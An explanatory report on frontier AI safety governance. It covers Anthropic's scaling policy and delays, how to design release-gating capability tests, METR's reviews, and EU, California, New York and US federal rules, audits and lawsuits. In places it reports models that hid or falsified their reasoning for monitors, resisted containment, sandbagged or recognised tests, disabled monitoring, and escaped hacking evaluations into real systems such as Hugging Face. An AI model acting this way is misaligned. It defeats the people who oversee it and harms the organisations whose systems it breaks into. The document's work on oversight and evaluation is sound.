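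Critics object that people had relied on the original promise. Holden Karnofsky explained the change in a LessWrong post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One commenter there recalled many conversations with Anthropic employees, almost all of whom had called the policy an explicit commitment and invited the commenter to hold the company to it. The commenter made an exception for Karnofsky, but another reader pointed out that he had written a report called *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*.

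This is one person's account of private conversations. In its defence, Anthropic says it always intended the policy to be a living document. But outsiders can't plan much around a commitment that its author can withdraw when it starts to matter. The collective action argument is a good reason not to stop for years while rivals carry on, but a much weaker reason not to pause for a few weeks, as Anthropic showed nine months later.

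### The delays of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining (the first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic will use the time to improve its security and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). Amodei called six weeks substantial in a field where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January.

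Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety and security work, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei expects them to make up some of the lost time, but far from all of it.

The announcement also covered two other delays, which some coverage confused with the first. Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that spot harmful requests, fell short of the standard it wanted for more capable models. It had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's release, but the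 passage it quotes from Amodei is about these two other decisions.

The pause on releases is the better example of a finding that changed what the company did. Anthropic examined its filters, judged them inadequate and held its models back. Amodei said that no specific incident or concern prompted the training delay, and that the aim was to hold the company to "a higher standard of safety". Neither ABC News nor Rojas mentions a test result that would end the delay.

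The policy also does not appear to have required the delay. In April 2026 Anthropic had clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought fit, even where the policy did not require it. This freedom is useful when the chief executive is worried, but it also lets Anthropic start training in January on his judgement alone.

Investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic had gone public 11 days earlier, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's price is weak evidence of why people were buying, but it doesn't support the idea that shareholders will always punish a delay.

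In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then get ahead. He asks instead for legislation to slow the most dangerous steps. Anthropic's voluntary measures are milder than the law he proposes. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research into more capable ones, Rojas notes, whereas Amodei recommends more than 60 days for everyone.

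Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already questioned whether the industry should set its own pace, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is friendlier to the proposals and accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests. But he considers its safety standards badly inadequate and thinks its attempt to lead by example also pushes rivals to build faster.

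### Staff who doubt the models can be released

Six days before Amodei's announcement, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, who said that the models had proved difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some models hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders expected to find a technical fix, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

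The sources are anonymous, and "many" could mean a small share of several thousand employees. But the sources work close to the evidence, and some told Mills they feared executives would put profit before safety.

One proposal under discussion was to keep future frontier models inside the companies. Anthropic's spokesperson answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. That seems right, because keeping a model internal protects the public from misuse by customers but does much less about a model that evades its developer's controls. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements, which could slow its releases.

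Neither company said that its staff could stop a release, though Anthropic's employees have some ways to object. At least 200 of them must receive each Risk Report without redactions, and any of them can anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy. At least one board member must receive any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer. But these channels are for breaches, and a launch that an employee thinks is reckless may not break any rule. The February rewrite probably made this more likely, because a policy with fewer firm promises is harder to breach.

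### What makes a finding binding

A rule with a number in it is easier to enforce. Anthropic's early policy required it to repeat its evaluations every three months, and in October 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round three days late. Anthropic could identify this trivial lapse only because the rule was exact. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that haste had made the tests worse. A promise to make "a strong argument" for safety sets no exact threshold, so a similarly small breach could not be identified.

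Exact rules don't help much if the developer alone decides whether they apply. One way Anthropic can cross its AI research threshold is if AI capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to the work, plausibly because of automated research. ABC News reported that in November 2026 the independent evaluator METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of AI. This does not meet the definition, which covers capabilities as a whole, uses a different baseline and requires signs of further acceleration. But it is close enough to make an outside opinion valuable, and under the policy Anthropic's own conclusion determines whether the threshold has been crossed.

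Anthropic must obtain a full outside review when a Risk Report covers a model beyond the threshold and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The trust can also demand a review at any time and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic has opened its work to outsiders without being required to, and METR reviewed part of one Risk Report in October 2026. However, reviewers get the report up to a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment, by which time the chief executive has already made the decision. Anthropic hopes to move the outside review ahead of the board's, which would be a real improvement if the outside review also came before the launch.

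Naming the decision-maker also helps. Anthropic's policy names two posts, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, so everyone knows whom to ask about a bad decision, while "OpenAI Leadership" could mean almost anyone senior. Both companies are weakest on independence. Anthropic's chief executive is responsible for its revenue as well as its safety. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves launches, interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives complaints about breaches, which is a lot of responsibility for one employee. At OpenAI, leadership can reject the advisory group's recommendation.

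Someone commissioning a gating assessment can't redesign the company, but can ask for a short written agreement before testing starts. The agreement should state which results would lead to which action, who will decide, and by what date. A board member who has no part in the launch should get a copy. The decision-maker could still depart from the agreement, but would have to explain why to that board member before the model was released.

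## Designing a test that decides a release

A gating assessment has to establish either that a model is below a capability threshold or, if it is above, that the safeguards hold. Testers can't observe either directly. They can only try hard to make the model do something dangerous, or to break through its filters, and treat their failure as evidence. The design of the test determines how strong that evidence is.

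### From a threat to an action

The designer starts with a threat scenario, which sets out who would do the harm and which part of the job is currently too hard for them. Suppose a developer fears that a small criminal gang could use its model to shut down a hospital's network. The gang can already buy a stolen password and write a ransom note, so testing the model on either task would waste time. It lacks someone who can use one password to take control of the whole network.

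Nobody can run that test on a working hospital, so the designer picks a proxy task, such as taking over a simulated network. Barnett and Thiergart note that a model's score on a standard set of questions predicts its score on more questions from the same set, but real attacks don't come from the set. The designer should write down where the simulation is easier to attack than a hospital and where it is harder.

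The next step is to set the threshold, which has to be based on the threat. If a skilled attacker would need 40 hours to take over a typical hospital network, a model reaches the threshold when it can do a job of that size for the gang.

Which model version to test depends on the claim the developer wants to make. A claim about capability requires the version without safeguards, which testers have to run in a sealed environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the company's models got into other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the four incidents.

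To support a claim about safeguards, a test needs to use the version that users get and cover every route by which they reach it, because a filter that passes every test still gives no protection on a route where it isn't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports such a gap, which lasted from May 2025 to April 2026.

Elicitation effort should at least match what the attacker could manage. For the gang, that means any hacking tool it could download and several weeks of skilled work. Testers can also train the model on the dangerous task itself, which customers usually can't do. This makes up for some of the tricks testers fail to think of. But Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers lose this advantage if somebody steals or publishes the model's weights.

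The developer also needs a safety margin, because it will keep improving the model and may not test again for months. Suppose the length of job that models can handle doubles every four months, the next test is six months away, and better tools could double the length the present model can handle. Six months of progress would multiply that length by 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, so the alarm should go off at 40 hours ÷ (2.8 × 2), or about 7 hours. If progress were twice as fast, it should go off at 2.5 hours.

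Such margins work only if a model can do the seven-hour job well before the 40-hour one. Barnett and Thiergart think developers have little basis for assuming this, since one new technique could give a model both abilities at once.

Finally, the developer fixes an action for each result, including the awkward ones:

| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| The model never takes over the 7-hour network, and a bigger budget doesn't help it | Release, and test again in six months |
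| It never takes over the 7-hour network, but was still improving when the budget ran out | Treat the ability as not ruled out, and either extend the test or add safeguards |
| It takes over the 7-hour network but not the 40-hour one | Release only with safeguards that have passed their own test |
| It takes over the 40-hour network | Hold the model back until outside testers have also failed to break the safeguards |
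| The tools failed, or the answers had leaked | No verdict, and the launch waits |

A team under pressure to launch will be most tempted to leave out the last row.

### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose the model fails to take over the seven-hour network in 30 independent attempts. If its true chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − p)^30. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. For n attempts:

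(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper bound on success per attempt | Chance of at least one success in ten tries, at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 26% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The last column matters because a criminal can usually try again. Even after 30 failures, the testers can't rule out that the model would have a better than even chance of getting the gang into the hospital within ten tries. One success in the 30 attempts would raise the upper bound to about 15%.

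More attempts are often affordable. One model's successful runs on UK AISI's Zero Energy range had a median cost of $168, and at that price 300 attempts would cost about $50,000. Failed runs may cost more, because they tend to continue until the budget runs out.

But the formula requires independent attempts, and testers can easily think their attempts are independent when they aren't. If they try ten networks 30 times each, and the model either can or can't handle a given network, the 300 failures count as only about ten independent ones, and the upper bound is 26%. If one missing piece of software caused every failure, they count as even fewer.

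The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of OpenAI's trick prompts about cyberattacks. If each new wording had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who tried ten would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once, and real attackers also learn from each refusal.

Each upper bound covers only the tested task, with the tools, prompts, budget and model version that the testers used, and it can be far too low under other conditions. GPT-4 Turbo's score on the same set of memory flaws rose from 5% to 71% after researchers gave it better tools. If the first team had made 1,000 independent attempts, its 95% interval would have run from about 4% to 6%, which is precise for the model with poor tools but far below its score with good ones.

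### From task to verdict in the GPT-6 Astra system card

OpenAI had to decide whether Astra met its "Critical" definition for cybersecurity, which concerns unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world systems. Taken at face value, Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench's 41 tasks means a true success rate of at least 93%. But the tasks cover only published flaws in one browser's JavaScript engine, and Astra may have remembered some of them. The test was also saturated, meaning the score was too close to the maximum to separate a good model from a better one.

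FrontierCyber came closer to the definition because it uses real products. Astra solved 38% of FrontierCyber's challenges, compared with 15% for the previous model, but OpenAI's definition doesn't include a percentage. OpenAI's experts watched the model break into a hardened operating-system kernel, which proves only that it can do so at least once. OpenAI had to judge whether the ability extends to "many" critical systems, and in its opinion the model was over the threshold.

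The decision then depended on safeguards. The evidence included the 91.5% refusal rate, although the definition again set no pass mark, and OpenAI's leadership judged the protections sufficient.

### When experts replace the score

Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated AI research had saturated by August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security staff. In its own report that month, Anthropic rated the risk from automated AI research "low", after arguing in February that it was very low.

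Anthropic based the February rating partly on a survey of how its own staff used Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026), the independent evaluator, found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Even if 20 randomly chosen employees all answered "no", the 95% upper bound on the share of staff who would say "yes" would be 14%, and staff can be wrong. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated research in an important field.

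By August, Anthropic was estimating how much AI had sped up its research. The public report said the speedup was "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just under two and a figure above two considered plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public report would have been more informative if it had described the speedup as "roughly two".

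METR then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic making its own estimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's capability index were rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. This measures the models' progress, which isn't quite what Anthropic had estimated, but it shows the difficulty with a threshold of two, because the interval includes values both above and below it.

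METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. That plausibility would have been enough to trigger action under the "cannot rule out" standard that OpenAI applied to Astra before testing was complete. Outsiders can't easily check either view because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

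Harder tasks can delay the point when experts have to take over. In a June progress report, METR (2026) drew on eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. A model is less likely to reach the maximum score on these than on a set of 41 known flaws. But eight tasks are too few for a useful percentage, so someone still has to interpret the results.

### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment case

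Judgement has an even larger role when the threat is the model itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the chance that its models' misalignment could lead to catastrophe. It covers models up to 15 July, including Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2, and raises the rating from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic argues that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can use covertly, and that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm. It considers it very unlikely that a model has severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects everything it does, given the record of earlier models, the way Anthropic trained these ones and the results of its alignment tests. It also argues that monitoring and other barriers would probably stop much of the remaining harm.

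In October, three METR researchers examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments.

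Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to its success in training the models to behave well.

They also judged that the report fell far short of what is needed to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The second criticism is more serious for an assessment that decides a release, because a "low" rating can't inform that decision if the method would have given the same rating when the risk was high.

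The internal version included examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. Those examples led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a board member or regulator who read only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much.

A verdict that depends on a model's limited capabilities also goes out of date quickly. METR (2025) had agreed a year earlier that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, again partly because of the models' limited capabilities. Each stronger model weakens that reason, and METR's November estimate suggests that Anthropic's models are improving faster than before. A release committee that relies on such a verdict should record which abilities it assumes the model lacks and reopen the decision if a test finds one of them.

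Other developers share Anthropic's difficulty. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that the field has no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Developers report scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those benchmarks.

### How gating tests fail

Weak elicitation is the easiest failure to spot, at least afterwards, because another team gets a much higher score from the same model. There are usually earlier signs. The score may still be rising when the budget runs out, or the transcripts may show the model stuck on a broken tool rather than on the problem. Refusals in a test of underlying ability are another sign, since they mean the safeguards were still on.

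A model may also recognise the test. It could then behave well because it expects to be watched, or it could deliberately do badly on a hacking test (which researchers call sandbagging) to make its developer less cautious. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, its main disagreement was that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the evidence of good behaviour. Anthropic's August report lists the same limitation.

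This failure can show in the model's written reasoning, if the model remarks that the scenario looks artificial. It can also show as a gap between the model's behaviour in tests and in ordinary use, or as failure on easy tasks by a model that solves harder ones. But a transcript without such remarks isn't reassuring if training has shaped what the model writes. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* how much grading pressure Anthropic's training put on its models' reasoning. Further training on the dangerous task can bring out an ability that a model is hiding, though Barnett and Thiergart note that this works only where people have examples to train on. It therefore can't be used to check for attacks that no human has thought of.

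Moving the threshold after seeing the result is a human failure, and readers can detect it by comparing the dates. Anthropic changed its thresholds for AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons between its February and August reports, and it rightly discloses this near the start of the August report. Tests improve, and a definition written two years ago may be useless now. A reader can check for abuse by applying both the old and the new threshold to the same result. If the model passes only under the new one, the developer owes a reason for the change other than the launch.

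### Deciding without an upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart argue that more thorough testing can't fix these problems. Testers observe behaviour and have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything a model can do. A model that fails today may succeed with new tools or more training, or may even pick up a missing skill from material it reads during the task. They conclude that a failure is not strong evidence that the model lacks the ability.

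That seems right for a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no tester found. It is too pessimistic about a criminal gang with less money and skill than the testers. If the testers fail to find a dangerous ability, that should lower the estimate of danger from the gang, and the question is by how much. In the earlier example of a developer choosing safeguards, a negative result was worth acting on if the test caught 80% of dangerous models, but not if it caught only 50%. Weak elicitation can reduce the share caught from 80% to 50% without anybody noticing. One partial check is to hide a known ability in a model and see whether the testers find it.

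A developer can make some decisions without an upper bound on the model's capabilities. If the model succeeds at the dangerous task, the developer knows it needs protections now, however much more the model might be able to do. When safeguards are cheap, the developer can assume the model is dangerous and spend the testing budget on trying to break the safeguards. It can also open access in stages, starting with vetted customers, and withdraw access if a customer finds something the testers missed.

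None of this helps much with the decision to publish a model's weights, which the developer can't take back. That decision depends more than any other on knowing the most a model could do.

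## Supplying regulators: legal triggers, filings and audits

A developer's release committee can act on a strong suspicion, and should when safeguards impose little burden. A regulator usually needs stronger evidence, because the developer can challenge its decision in court. The regulator has to decide whether a legal duty applies, whether the developer met it, and whether to investigate or seek a penalty. The first decision often requires no capability test. For the others, how the developer tested and what it said about the results can matter more than the score.

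Suppose a developer reports that its model took over a simulated hospital network in 3 of 100 attempts, and the regulator's testers repeat the exercise and succeed in 9 of 100. If the true success rate were 6% for both teams, a gap at least that wide would arise by chance about one time in ten, so the gap alone doesn't show that the developer seriously understated the model's ability. With 30 and 90 successes in 1,000 attempts each, chance could not plausibly explain the difference. The developer could still reply that the regulator had better tools, a bigger budget or a later version of the model, and nobody could settle the argument unless the original report recorded what the developer had used.

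A test for a regulator has to be reproducible: a second team following the written method should get the same result within a stated margin. The file should identify the exact model version and say whether its safeguards were on. It should also include the prompts, tools, budget, scoring rule, assumptions and every run, with the reasons for discarding any. METR, for example, could object to Anthropic counting missing answers in a staff survey as "no" only because it could see that Anthropic had done so. If a developer retires a model without keeping a working copy, a regulator may have only old transcripts to examine.

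### Filings in Europe, California and New York

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that it classes as posing "systemic risk". The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet them. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show the European Commission that it complies by other means. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

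Under that chapter, a developer sends the Commission's AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable, normally by the time it puts the model on the European market. The report includes random samples of inputs and outputs from the evaluations, so officials can examine more than the scores. The Code also calls for reproducible tests, elicitation that matches what realistic attackers could achieve and, in many cases, independent outside evaluators.

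California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers* explains that a developer must post a transparency report before releasing a new frontier model. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe any third-party evaluations, which the law doesn't require. They may redact sensitive details but must keep the full version for five years.

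A report tied to a release can't cover a model that only the developer's staff use. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. The National Law Review describes these as quarterly filings. The California Legislature exempted them from the state's public records law, which probably makes developers more candid but prevents outsiders from checking whether the office uses the summaries.

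The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers both capability and propensity. It includes expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon, which a capability test can address fairly directly. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) also lists cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control, and a hacking score alone isn't enough to assess either risk.

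New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 made it similar to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so developers do not yet have to file anything under it.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force; the Act gave the Commission enforcement powers from August 2026 | In force | Takes effect in January 2027 |
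| Compute threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations, with more duties for developers earning over $500 million a year | 10^26 operations and over $500 million a year |
| Main filing | Model Report to the AI Office, normally by market launch | Public report before release; confidential summaries on internal use | Similar to California's, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
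| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| What the authority can do | Demand documents, test the model, order its restriction or withdrawal, and fine | Attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation | Attorney general can sue for up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

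A test result's value to each authority depends largely on the powers in the last row. The Commission can take a model off the European market, so evidence of a dangerous ability could affect whether people there can use it. In California, only the attorney general can enforce SB 53, and the remedy is a civil penalty (McGuireWoods, 2025), so a result is useful there mainly as evidence that a developer broke a reporting duty or made a false statement.

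The penalties differ in size too. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California. A developer that cared only about fines would put most of its effort into the European filing.

### Compute decides who files

Under all three laws, the number of operations used in training can trigger a duty, but most of what the developer then reports concerns capability. A developer could therefore train a dangerous model below California's threshold and would not have to report on it to the state.

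The European rules allow some use of capability evidence at this first stage. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, partly on the basis of its benchmark results. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk. That argument has to rest largely on what the model failed to do, which is weak evidence if the developer made little effort to elicit the model's capabilities, so officials should be slow to accept it in that case.

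SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes, so vague wording in that framework can become a legal problem. The law was about six weeks old when Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported a watchdog's allegation that OpenAI had broken it by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The watchdog read OpenAI's framework as requiring extra safeguards for any model with "High" hacking ability, while OpenAI said the wording meant models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

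More test runs would not have resolved that. An assessor can help beforehand by asking the developer to state which measured abilities trigger which safeguards, and whether one ability is enough to trigger a safeguard.

### A federal order with a capability trigger

The US federal government chose a capability threshold instead. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking AI models' hacking abilities and to set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

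The order also provides for a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Officials can help choose those partners. This part of the order does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit.

An earlier draft of the order proposed 90 days. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reports that Trump rejected that draft hours before a planned signing. David Sacks, a White House adviser, welcomed the shorter period because developers could take part without delaying their releases. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the order an important step.

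Thirty days may be too short to find out why a model fails and try again with better tools, although it is long enough to repeat a 15-hour network attack many times. Rosen and O’Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, point out that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time developers gave them. Their colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, also want the benchmark to cover biology, automated AI research, and models that developers never plan to release. They see no role in it for independent evaluators.

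The order sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and repairing software flaws, and it directs the cybersecurity agency CISA to help hospitals, community banks and utilities get defensive tools. Learning a month early that a model can break a common product would help officials decide what to fix first. But the order gives them no power to stop the developer from releasing the model.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies further gaps. Major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or the review could be too short. Collecting sensitive model details in federal systems also gives hackers a new target.

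Critics disagree about how voluntary the scheme is. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, quoted by Breaking Defense, warned developers, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The NSA decides which models get the label using a benchmark that developers can't see or contest. But it would struggle to test an unreleased model without the developer's cooperation, so if a company refuses, the label may come too late to affect the model's release.

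### Keeping the framework private

The benchmark was going to be classified anyway, but officials chose to keep the voluntary framework secret too, which the order did not require. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that they briefed only invited companies, leaving everyone else without details, including allied governments that might want to be trusted partners. The White House declined to comment.

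There is a reasonable case for keeping parts of it private. Public tasks could leak into training data, as old browser flaws seem to have done for GPT-6 Astra, and a developer could use them to tune a model to score just below the threshold. A list of tasks that worry the NSA might also interest attackers. Developers will probably tell officials more about unreleased models if those officials can keep the information confidential.

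Semafor reported that some in the industry object that companies can't sensibly volunteer for a process they haven't seen. It also reported a harsher criticism from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials treat similar models alike.

The arguments for secrecy apply mostly to the tasks and scores. They are much weaker for the rules on who may apply, how long a review lasts, how officials protect a model and how a developer can object to its label. The administration could have published those rules and kept the tasks and scores secret. Its decision not to publish them makes the designation harder to defend if anyone challenges it.

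### Testing agreements and an informal request

A month before the order, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that CAISI will test the companies' models before deployment, in classified environments, and will study versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements build on earlier voluntary ones, and CAISI cannot penalise a company or block a release. A regulator can use CAISI's findings only if it receives them, which is harder for outsiders to confirm now that CAISI has halted its public reports.

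The government can still pressure AI developers without a licensing power. In June, Semafor reported that the White House had asked OpenAI to release its next model only to users the government approved. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration used separate powers to require Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities.

Officials may have had good reasons for both steps, but a developer can't prepare evidence for a decision without knowing what it depends on. If officials want to ask for limits again, they could at least state in advance what kind of result would prompt the request and what evidence about safeguards would end it.

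### What an auditor can add

Most of the measures above concern what a model can do, but the White House accord of September 2026 is mainly about how companies control their models. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its message to companies as "police yourselves". Free Press Journal's *Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* lists four layers: controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary but leaves room for later legislation.

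The agreement had no deadlines until December, when the White House announced some after meeting the six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. By 31 December 2026, each company must form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies promised only to "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by that date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

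According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". A capability score can't establish that, but an auditor could examine several things that bear on it:

- whether the model that the developer tested is the one it released
- whether the report includes all the runs, or only the flattering ones
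- whether the filters and monitoring worked on every route into the model, and for how long
- whether the people named in the safety policy saw the findings before they decided, and then did what the policy required
- whether the number of incidents in the company's logs matches the number it disclosed.

The gap in Anthropic's biology filters shows why the third item matters. An auditor with access to the system's configuration and logs could have found the gap, but only by examining a period of months rather than a single day. Computer security auditors already make this distinction.

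An auditor giving an honest opinion would state that the company followed a named procedure between two dates, and would list any exceptions. Neither auditors nor testers can certify that a model is safe or that it lacks a dangerous ability.

The accord makes even that difficult. Companies have to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, and the word "internal" suggests that each company may write its own. Six auditors could then approve six quite different sets of controls. Each company also chooses its auditor and presumably pays the fee. A shared standard, and a rule that the auditor reports directly to the board committee, would add more to the value of these audits than a hiring deadline does.

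### Safety evidence in court

Safety evidence can reach people the tester never had in mind. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a hacking evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September and sued the company on 16 November. The subpoena was part of an investigation that his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes as covering incidents caused by OpenAI's models.

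The suit relies on general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants restitution, court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from those practices, and $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of the competition law. The court has not ruled on any of these claims. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports the response of an OpenAI spokesperson, who said that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI developer has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack.

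The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its models could find new flaws and carry out attacks on their own, yet tested them without safeguards in an environment they could escape. On that argument, a high score on a hacking test helps to show that the harm was foreseeable. A developer that measures a dangerous ability should therefore record what it then did to make its testing safer, since a court may later ask about it.

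The state also alleges in its complaint that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The difference may have an innocent explanation, such as different definitions of an incident or counts made on different dates, but OpenAI will need dated records of how it counted to show this. An auditor could have raised this kind of discrepancy before a prosecutor did.

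Other potential litigants want the same records. Park reports that fifteen Republican state attorneys general have demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence about the July attack. SB 53 doesn't let private groups sue over breaches of its rules, but *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), by the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other organisations, uses the same competition law as the state against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX.

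These cases could make developers more careful, or just more guarded. Bonta cites OpenAI's own reports that its agents had disabled monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. A company lawyer might conclude that publishing less, or even testing less, is safer. Lawmakers could weaken that incentive by requiring every large developer to test and disclose, so that a frank company doesn't give plaintiffs evidence that its less open rivals never produced.

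## Tracking capability trends for ministers and legislators

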